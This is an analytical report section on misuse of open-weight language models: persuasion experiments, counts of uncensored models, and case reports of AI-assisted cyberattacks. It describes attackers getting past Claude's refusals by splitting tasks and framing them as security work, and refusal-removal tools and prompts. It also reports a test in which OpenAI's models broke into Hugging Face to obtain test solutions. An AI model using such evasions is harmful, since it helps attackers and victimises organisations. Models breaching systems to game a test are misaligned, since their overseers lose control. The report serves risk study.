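Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but MamayLM makes the pattern less clear. It is also meant for Ukrainians, yet it averaged 77.5% in the same test, nearly identical to Saiga's average. The two Ukrainian models scored very differently and the study included only one Russian model, so it can't establish a general effect of either kind of fine-tuning. It does show that a model's intended audience doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond.

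The researchers suggest that Saiga's training data may have included more Russian-language writing that debunks these claims, and that Lapa's may have included little political argument in Russian. They didn't have the data to check this.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. In one analysis, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but gave that position only 35%. In the briefer format, it gave the same position 75%. A percentage from a single format can therefore misrepresent what a reader would conclude from the answer.

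None of these developers set out to spread propaganda. Fine-tuning changed something they may not have thought to test, as it did in the models that lost their refusals after harmless training. A government or news organisation that plans to use a local version of an open model should test it on disputed subjects in every language its readers use.

### Persuading a person in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models, some open and some closed, about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between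 people whom the model tried to persuade and a control group.

An effect of 10 points means average agreement rose 10 points on this scale, for instance from 45 to 55. It doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides.

The researchers studied what makes a model persuasive. Using ten times more computing in pretraining increased the persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points (27%). Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, despite widespread worries about tailored propaganda.

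Post-training could matter more than any of these. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times more computing power. Across the experiments, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

The researchers tried two ways to make the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The second method used a separate model to score several possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

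Fine-tuning the small model itself had no clear effect. The improvement came from using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a large closed model, to choose among the small model's replies. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small open model can become this persuasive on its own, or that an open model could score the replies equally well. The lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, described the result too loosely in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement when he said that very small models can be "fine-tuned" to match large proprietary ones.

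Most of the persuasive effect also didn't depend on special training. The small Llama shifted people's views by about 6 points after the researchers trained it only for general conversation. Selecting among its replies increased that effect by half.

A second set of experiments compared AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that prompted AI moved participants by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public chosen at random and 7.2 for those who had done best in a three-week persuasion tournament. This comparison matters for marginal risk because an influence operation without AI would have to hire people to argue for it.

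### Persuasive answers were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models. They found that 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting Llama's most persuasive replies reduced its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning, which had not made Llama more persuasive, improved its accuracy by 4.9 points.

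The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims a model made did predict persuasion, with each additional claim linked to an increase of about 0.3 points. A model that has to produce many facts quickly seems to run out of accurate ones and start making false claims.

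Fact-checking would therefore catch many errors without removing most of the persuasive effect. A propagandist could also persuade people with claims that are mostly true but all favour one side, and these are harder to label as disinformation.

When the researchers combined the most effective model, instructions and training, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. A month after one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

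### Is text or reach the bottleneck?

The main objection to worrying about AI propaganda is that text was already cheap to produce. A propaganda operation's hardest task is getting people to notice its posts and trust its accounts, and a better language model doesn't give it an audience. The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown.

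This objection applies well to large state operations. Quelle and colleagues mention the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on online influence. An organisation with that much money and material gains little from another source of text. A small group that can't pay for writers gains more, but it has fewer ways to reach people.

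The persuasion experiments show that a conversation persuades people more than a post does. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. At nine minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take human operators 15,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year, whereas a language model can hold many conversations at once.

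But the researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, so they had participants' attention at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on what their results mean in practice. Few people may choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with an AI, and the long, detailed conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

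A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. If people who don't take part are unaffected, the average lasting change across a target population is

average change = share reached × share who stay × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose, for illustration, that an operation reaches 5% of a population, 10% of those people stay for a full conversation, and 40% of the effect lasts. With an immediate effect of 6 points, the population average moves by 0.012 points on the 100-point scale. Raising the effect to 9 points, as in the Llama experiment, increases this to 0.018. Reaching half of the population with the weaker model would increase it to 0.12. Finding a larger audience can therefore help an operation far more than making its model more persuasive when only a few people are paying attention.

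The calculation also shows two cases where the objection fails. An operation aimed at a small group, such as the members of a local party or an online community, may not need a large audience. A company or government that runs a popular chatbot already has a large audience, and its users start the conversations themselves. Kamińska and Klynina's results matter most for popular chatbots, because a fine-tuned model could spread a political slant there without fake accounts.

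Simulations can follow a campaign through all of these stages, although the audience isn't real. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a social network of 10,000 simulated citizens and added 1,000 accounts run by a simulated influence operation. They relied on prompting, mostly with the open model Gemma 4 31B. The operation planned and posted messages and adjusted its tactics, and the researchers compared the results with runs without it.

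In 13 pairs of runs, the operation increased average trust in Russia by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 and support for eating insects by the same amount. A separate campaign reduced trust in public institutions by 0.34. These are small changes for an operation that controlled one in eleven accounts and had contact with about half of the citizens.

The sizes of these changes say little about real people, because the researchers chose the rule that produced them. Each time a simulated citizen saw a relevant post, the program calculated

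change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive a language model judged the post to be, γ is that model's confidence, d is the direction of the post, τ is the citizen's trust in the post's source, u is how easily the citizen changes their mind, and r reduces the effect of repeated posts. The researchers set λ, the speed at which beliefs on a subject change, and doubling it would roughly double the result. Olejnik and colleagues say they aren't estimating real persuasion.

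The simulation is more useful for showing that different measures of influence can give different results. The citizens' beliefs about Russia and about eating insects changed by almost the same amount, but about 3% of their own posts were about trust in Russia and only 1% were about eating insects. Someone who counted only posts would have thought the Russia campaign was three times as successful. Researchers who study real operations face the same problem, because they can usually see posts and shares but not beliefs.

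Hate speech needs its own assessment because it can do harm without persuading anyone. A threatening or degrading message can hurt the person it targets even if nobody else reads it. None of the large persuasion trials measured this kind of harm. GPT-4chan showed how much material one person could produce, and the experiments on refusal removal showed how easily someone can get a model to write hate speech.

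## Surveys of modified models that are shared and sold

People outside laboratories have published thousands of open models with weakened or missing safeguards, mostly on Hugging Face. Researchers and journalists have counted these models, the programs built on them and the internet-connected computers that run open models. Uncensored models are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell how many people use them to cause harm.

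### Five counts of one site

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Some of the models' makers advertised them for cyberattacks. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gave a figure of over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure included only models changed by one method, which edits the weights without further training.

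Other researchers searched more widely. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored. They mapped which models and training datasets came from which others, then used machine learning on the map to infer which models lacked safeguards. 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results into modified models, copies and false matches.

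| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models that probably lack safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages that matched certain words | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Pages linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models changed by one method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | over 6,500 |

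These numbers don't form a series. The counts of 12,360 in March 2026 and 6,500 in July used different definitions, so the lower figure doesn't show that half the models had disappeared. Only 3,471 of the pages 10a Labs counted were original modifications, and most of the rest were compressed copies. Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", so that count may include models whose makers never altered the refusals. The models in that count were also a small share of the more than 2 million on the site at the time.

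Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition, which includes models whose developers never added proper safeguards. The most downloaded model in their study, at almost 20 million downloads, is the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It and six other ordinary releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of the study's roughly 179 million downloads, or about 40%. Nobody had stripped safeguards from these seven models, so the download total is a poor measure of demand for modified ones.

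### Few copiers, many copies

Every count that covers several years shows strong growth. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in 2025 and suggested this might be because developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify.

In November 2025, a free tool reduced refusal removal to a single command. 10a Labs explains that people previously had to understand a model's internal workings to do it. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts making them rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

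The tool produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which implies that people were still making about 155 models a month by other means, more than the earlier total. The tool therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the increase.

Most makers publish a single model. Other accounts then compress the models so that they run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and three accounts had made 52% of these copies. Because of these copies, deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they surveyed on at least one of five other hosting sites.

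People mostly modify models that are already popular. Meta's Llama family is the most common starting point in the studies, but the share of new uncensored models of Chinese origin rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the change mainly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models. Modified versions of Microsoft's Phi models became rarer, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that their safeguards are harder to remove, though lower demand for Phi would also explain the decline.

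A model's size matters more for judging the danger than the number of copies. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the pages in the 10a Labs count, because they run on laptops and home graphics cards. Dombrowski and colleagues found that small models have smaller safety gaps, so a single uncensored copy of a very capable model could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

### How soon copies appear

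The number of uncensored models jumped after several major releases in 2023, including Llama 2 in July and a Mistral model that autumn. Sokhansanj infers that some groups have a routine for modifying new models quickly. The study counted models by month, so it can't show whether the first uncensored versions took days or weeks to appear.

A recent case gives a tighter limit on the delay between a model's release and the appearance of a modified copy. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found an account advertising an unrestricted version, so the delay was at most eleven days. No systematic study of this delay appears to be public, and one prominent model's case doesn't show how long modification usually takes.

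The advertisement also doesn't show that the modification had much effect. The original Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in AISI's hacking tests, so an "unrestricted" version could not have refused fewer.

### What the label tells a user

Models labelled as uncensored usually comply with harmful requests more often. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the uncensored models they had counted on 55 harmful requests and got answers without a refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware, 81% of those about political campaigning and 53% of those involving hate, insults or violence.

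Many shared models still refuse a fifth to a third of harmful requests, but several laboratory experiments brought refusals close to zero. Some makers of the shared models may have used weaker methods or stopped early. The laboratory figures are therefore a better guide to what a competent attacker can do than the survey figures, which better reflect what a casual user will find.

The two surveys, like the laboratory experiments, did not test whether the answers would work. Sokhansanj found that about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense and concluded that users do not have to give up capability. That conclusion is too strong, because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

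Labels are also a poor guide to what a model is good at. Lin and colleagues searched the models' tags and descriptions and found 413 models (about 4% of the total) that mentioned offensive cybersecurity, 238 (about 2%) that mentioned hateful or insulting speech, and 3,446 that mentioned sexual role-play. Propaganda was not one of their ten categories, though a general uncensored model could write it.

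Stokel-Walker's article describes a modified GLM-5.3 whose makers say it was built for offensive hacking and has produced working ransomware in tests. The original GLM-5.3 had refused nothing in Irregular's hacking tests. Both versions would need to be tested on the same tasks to show whether the extra training made the model more skilled or whether the original could have done the same work.

Some models carry labels that lure people into downloading malware. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face found five that hid malicious software for Windows. At least two of the five were labeled "uncensored". The five files had been downloaded 2,428 times, and some of the people who downloaded them may have been looking for a hacking tool and become victims.

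### Why downloads are not users

The models in Sokhansanj's count together had at least 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Uncensored models are popular enough to matter, but they make up a small part of open-model use.

Hugging Face publishes download counts per model, not per person. Someone who starts a fresh rented computer every day and downloads the same model each time adds 365 downloads in a year, so the count can overstate the number of users. It can also understate that number, because a single download can supply a chat service with thousands of customers or a copy that people pass on privately, and nobody knows which error is larger.

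Five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads of uncensored models and twenty supplied 85.8%, so most of these models have few users. A download also doesn't show whether the user is writing a novel, testing a company's security or preparing a fraud.

### Programs built on uncensored models

The programs that use a model give a better idea of its purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, that included or recommended an uncensored model. Chatbots made up 37% of them and cybersecurity tools 16%. The company classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

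Lin and colleagues searched the same site earlier and found 229 such programs. They judged only 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, and none were for hacking. Most of the others seemed to have harmless purposes.

The later study may have found more malicious programs because people had since built more of them, but the methods also differed. Two security professionals reviewed the programs for Lin and colleagues and had to agree on each. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI model and did not measure how often the model was wrong. Its definition of malicious also covered any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The 25% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

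10a Labs found that the number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the new removal tool caused the surge in models, and coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with one command. Ease of installation seems to have driven this kind of use more than the number of models available did.

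### Services sold as unrestricted chatbots

Criminals have been selling unrestricted chatbots since open models were far weaker than they are now. *Malla*, a 2024 study by three of the same researchers, examined 212 malicious services and identified eight language models behind them. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated exploit code. Some sellers ran uncensored models, and others used jailbreaks on models that still refused harmful requests.

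A company can cut off a seller who resells its chatbot, but not one who runs an open model.

The 2025 study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to showing how common each approach is. They found 188 web services that appeared to offer uncensored text, and could identify the models behind 65 of them from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Of those 65 services, 52 (80%) offered at least one uncensored open model. But 37 of the 52 also offered closed models or models with safeguards, which means that many sellers combine the two approaches.

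These figures don't apply directly to criminal hacking services, because only 10 of the 52 offered help with hacking or malicious code, while 37 offered sexual role-play. The researchers also could not identify the models behind the other 123 services, and those sellers may have differed from the rest. A buyer may pay for a "custom" model that anyone could download. One popular role-play service charged from $19.99 a month for membership and used two free open models, which it had renamed, apparently to hide where they came from.

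Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished services. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative, and one shared the code. Free instructions like these could reduce the market for paid services while making the activity harder to observe.

The search relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who kept their model secret or only resold a commercial chatbot. Thirty-two is therefore a minimum, and the listings can't show what share of criminal chatbots use open models. The listings also contain sellers' claims, which may be false.

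### Models reachable from the internet

Researchers can also look for open models by scanning the internet for computers that run them. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 exposed services in April 2025. This total counts services rather than language models, and includes 24,531 programming notebooks and tens of thousands of chat dashboards. About half of the services, 155,423, were copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

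Five months later, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported only 10,600 public Ollama computers, of which 1,500 answered a test question. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, then reported 175,108 in 130 countries.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. SentinelLABS added up every computer it had seen over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, so SentinelLABS's total overstates how many were online at any one time. Hou and colleagues searched a commercial search engine's index for features of known programs, but a match doesn't prove that a working model would respond.

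SentinelLABS found that 201 of these computers, about 0.1%, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. These instructions are prompts, so they don't show that anyone had changed the model's weights. SentinelLABS calls the figure a lower bound because it could see only the instructions that the computers revealed.

The exposed computers pose a different risk, because if the owner has set no password, a stranger can use the model to write spam or propaganda while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the computers also listed tool use among their models' capabilities, which might let an intruder reach other software or private files. The scan measured how many computers were open to such misuse, not how often it happened. It can't detect models that criminals keep on private machines, so it is better at finding potential victims than attackers.

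### Lawful uses and easy access

The developer of a popular refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". In the WYSU report, the same developer objects to a few companies deciding what AI may discuss, and warns that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Others quoted there say that security researchers can use such models to study attacks, and that police can use them to simulate a terrorist plot.

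The tool's developer also says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). The model descriptions give this claim little support. Lin and colleagues counted 3,446 models for sexual role-play but only 1,390 for professional tasks, a group that included coding, medical advice and offensive security. Much of the sexual material is probably legal, although the researchers also found role-play that sexualised children. The developer could therefore be wrong about the reason for the demand but still right that most users aren't criminals, since lawful use isn't always research.

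Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, but he told Stokel-Walker that they are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He thinks determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone copies with the safeguards already removed makes unrestricted models available to people who could not have made their own. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

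Woodward's argument was stronger when removing refusals took expertise. A free tool can now do it in minutes, so a criminal saves little effort by getting a small model that has already been modified. The savings are much greater for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to modify.

Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the weight-editing method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He said he would like a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits, in which users could adapt a model without removing every safeguard.

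The leading open models seldom refuse hacking work that looks like security research, so an uncensored copy adds little for a professional or an attacker doing that work. Uncensored copies make more difference for requests that the original models often refuse. Kimi K3, for example, often refuses requests for state propaganda.

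## Case reports of attacks and influence campaigns

In most public reports of AI-assisted attacks, the attackers used closed models or open models with no known modifications. The clearest case of a modified model in a real campaign comes from Russian propaganda. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a cyberattack in which the attacker used an open model fine-tuned for hacking.

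A case report can have strong evidence of which model was used but weak evidence of who used it, or the reverse. For example, investigators who recover an attacker's files may know exactly which model wrote the commands but not whom the attacker worked for.

### Closed models used through an account

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to the policy site Just Security, the attackers went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People supervised the operation and built the software around the model, but Claude did roughly 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers divided the job into small tasks and got Claude to do them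 by presenting them as work to fix security flaws.

Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so it is very unlikely to be wrong about which model was used. It also attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Attribution is harder than identifying the model, and outsiders largely have to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

Unlike the espionage group, the attacker in a second case had little skill. The security researchers OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server on which the attacker had been running Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out which flaws to look for, wrote the exploits and collected passwords. The attacker easily got past most of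 the agents' refusals. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* adds that the attacker could be identified from the logs and located in Addis Ababa. Few cases have better evidence, because the researchers could read the whole working directory.

Gambit Security described a larger theft in April 2026. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit says the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

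*Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a fourth case, in which Russian-speaking hackers used Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, in ransomware attacks. The summary is vague about the model involved. Cursor can run on models from several developers, so its name alone doesn't identify the one the hackers used.

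None of these attackers needed to fine-tune a model. They got closed models to help by disguising the work or just by asking, although the companies that ran the models could have closed their accounts at any time. Closing accounts is less effective than it seems, because criminals also use other people's accounts. Check Point Research found that they steal AI customers' access keys at scale from compromised computers. A criminal with many stolen keys can switch to another when a company blocks one.

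### Open models as released

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its fullest public statement on AI-assisted attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise since September and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which are programs that direct a model through an attack, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because the statement groups open models with resellers, who sell access to models that run on a company's servers, it doesn't show how many of the attacks involved open models.

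The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools already available to a typical attacker. On this account, the marginal risk comes from speed, persistence and low cost. The attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect for now, but the agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents. But CISA gave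 no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

Martin reports nothing about modified models in the NCSC's statement, and the FBI names no AI model in its December warning. Three weeks earlier, the FBI had been more specific in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), though it did not mention modified models there either. ARTEX's developer published the framework in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It contains no model of its own and connects to outside providers. On the attackers' systems that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI explains this choice by the models' ability, their low cost and their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as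 a security test.

Cheap models that rarely refused requests seem to have suited these attackers better than the most capable ones. As in AISI's tests, the models seem to have refused little even before any fine-tuning to remove refusals.

Calling DeepSeek an open model can also mislead. Anyone can download its weights, but attackers can also use it through DeepSeek or another host. Someone who uses the standard hosted version hasn't fine-tuned it, and the host may have records of their prompts. The reports on ARTEX rarely specify whether the attackers downloaded the model or used a hosted version.

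CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-based group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and, according to The Hacker News, planted malicious software at nine. That is less than 5% of the targets, but an automated campaign can succeed despite many failures. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the successes included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, and that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it recovered transcripts of the agents at work, which are good evidence about the model.

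Microsoft blamed another group aligned with the Chinese state for an attack on the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's original November alert overstated the attack's scale, saying it had enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. A copy published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes "attempted sign-ins" instead, which agrees with Microsoft's account.

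Criminals have used the framework too. The FBI says that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. The framework's spread is a simpler explanation for the autumn's rise in attacks than any change to the models.

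Some attackers combine closed and open models. CrowdStrike examined four groups active between May and August 2026, one working in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open models. The group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 Argentine health care organisations.

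In one case, refusals do seem to have pushed an attacker towards an open model. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek while Western services refused offensive tasks. Safeguards on closed models evidently stop some people some of the time, though the less skilled attacker in the OALABS case got past them.

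### A propaganda network with its own models

The best-documented user of modified models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was generating articles with its own uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, instead of relying on Western AI companies. The network had created more than 300 websites that year, which posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers and targeted readers in the United States, France, Canada, Germany and elsewhere. Recorded Future thought it very likely that an American living in Moscow ran the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

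By running its own models, the network avoids relying on companies that could notice the operation and close its account. This does not necessarily make the articles more persuasive. Removing the model's refusals may have helped only moderately, since an unmodified later model from the same family, Llama 4 Maverick, promoted most state-linked claims in Quelle and colleagues' tests. An uncensored model still saves the operator from rewording requests or discarding refusals across thousands of articles.

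Recorded Future rated CopyCop's impact as significant compared with other Russian networks. The network's stories regularly drew high engagement from real users, and some had entered mainstream political debate, though engagement doesn't show how many people believed them. CopyCop used language models to produce stories in volume, but it relied on pro-Russian influencers with existing audiences to spread its most important claims. Much of its reach came from them.

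According to HEAL Security's account of an OpenAI investigation, the operators of a Chinese campaign ran the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines to monitor people, profile them and create content. They used ChatGPT to polish documents and reports. The targets included dissidents abroad, human rights groups and foreign officials, and the records described more than 100 tactics. HEAL Security doesn't report whether the operators had modified the local models.

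OpenAI learned about the local models because the operators described their work in ChatGPT. If the operators had also used Qwen to write their reports, OpenAI would not have seen any of their activity.

### How investigators learn which model it was

Most of the public record depends on that kind of luck. In the cases below, investigators identified the model either from a company's records or because the attackers failed to protect theirs.

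| Case | Model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's records |
| Fourteen companies | Claude and Codex | Sessions recovered from a server |
| Mexican government | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Recovered attack files |
| Four groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Servers left open to the internet |
| More than 200 organisations, October 2026 | DeepSeek and another model | Transcripts exposed by the attackers' controller |
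| Chinese influence operation | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and ChatGPT | Operators' ChatGPT sessions |

When a careful attacker runs a model on a private computer, the victim sees network traffic and perhaps some malicious code, but these seldom show which model produced them, let alone whether someone had fine-tuned it.

Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, and the models correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. OpenAI could identify the models responsible because it was running them, but if an attacker had used a downloaded model, only the attacker would have had that information.

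Misuse of closed models is also easier to detect because their developers look for it and publish what they find. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 threat-actor labels to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Nobody can produce a similar list for people who run GLM or Llama on their own computers. The large share of closed models in public cases is therefore weak evidence of their share of all attacks.

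### The argument from silence

On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards gave malicious people significantly more hacking ability. A week later Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. According to Blanco's summary in *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert pointed out that more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

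Lambert's argument has some force. If a downloadable model as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3 were enough by itself to cause a wave of disasters, some sign should have appeared fairly soon. People who predict harm from each new release should also say when they expect it, because otherwise the absence of harm could never count as evidence against their predictions.

Private use of a model leaves no provider logs, which could explain why no attack has been tied to GLM-5.3. But the missing logs are a poor answer to the claim that serious attacks have not increased, because a company whose data is stolen can often tell that something went wrong, whatever software the thief used.

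The other reply is that both harm and public reports take time. Attackers must first learn to use a model, and investigators then have to find the attack and decide when to publish. The dates of known cases support this. Gambit published its account of the Mexican intrusions almost two months after they ended, partly to give the victims time to respond. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied were active until August and became public in late October. But CrowdStrike published its report on the 200 organisations only 12 days after the activity it had tracked began. A month without public reports is therefore still evidence, though weak.

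A simple calculation shows how weak. If attackers use a model in N serious attacks, the expected number of public reports that name it is

expected reports = N × share noticed × share with the model identified × share published in time

Suppose that victims notice half of the attacks, and that investigators identify the model in 10% of those and publish 30% of these findings within the period. Each attack then has a 1.5% chance of producing a public report that names the model. With 20 attacks, the expected number of reports is 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is about 74% if the attacks are independent. With 200 attacks, that chance falls to about 5%. On these invented figures, an absence of reports would be good evidence against hundreds of serious attacks but only weak evidence against twenty.

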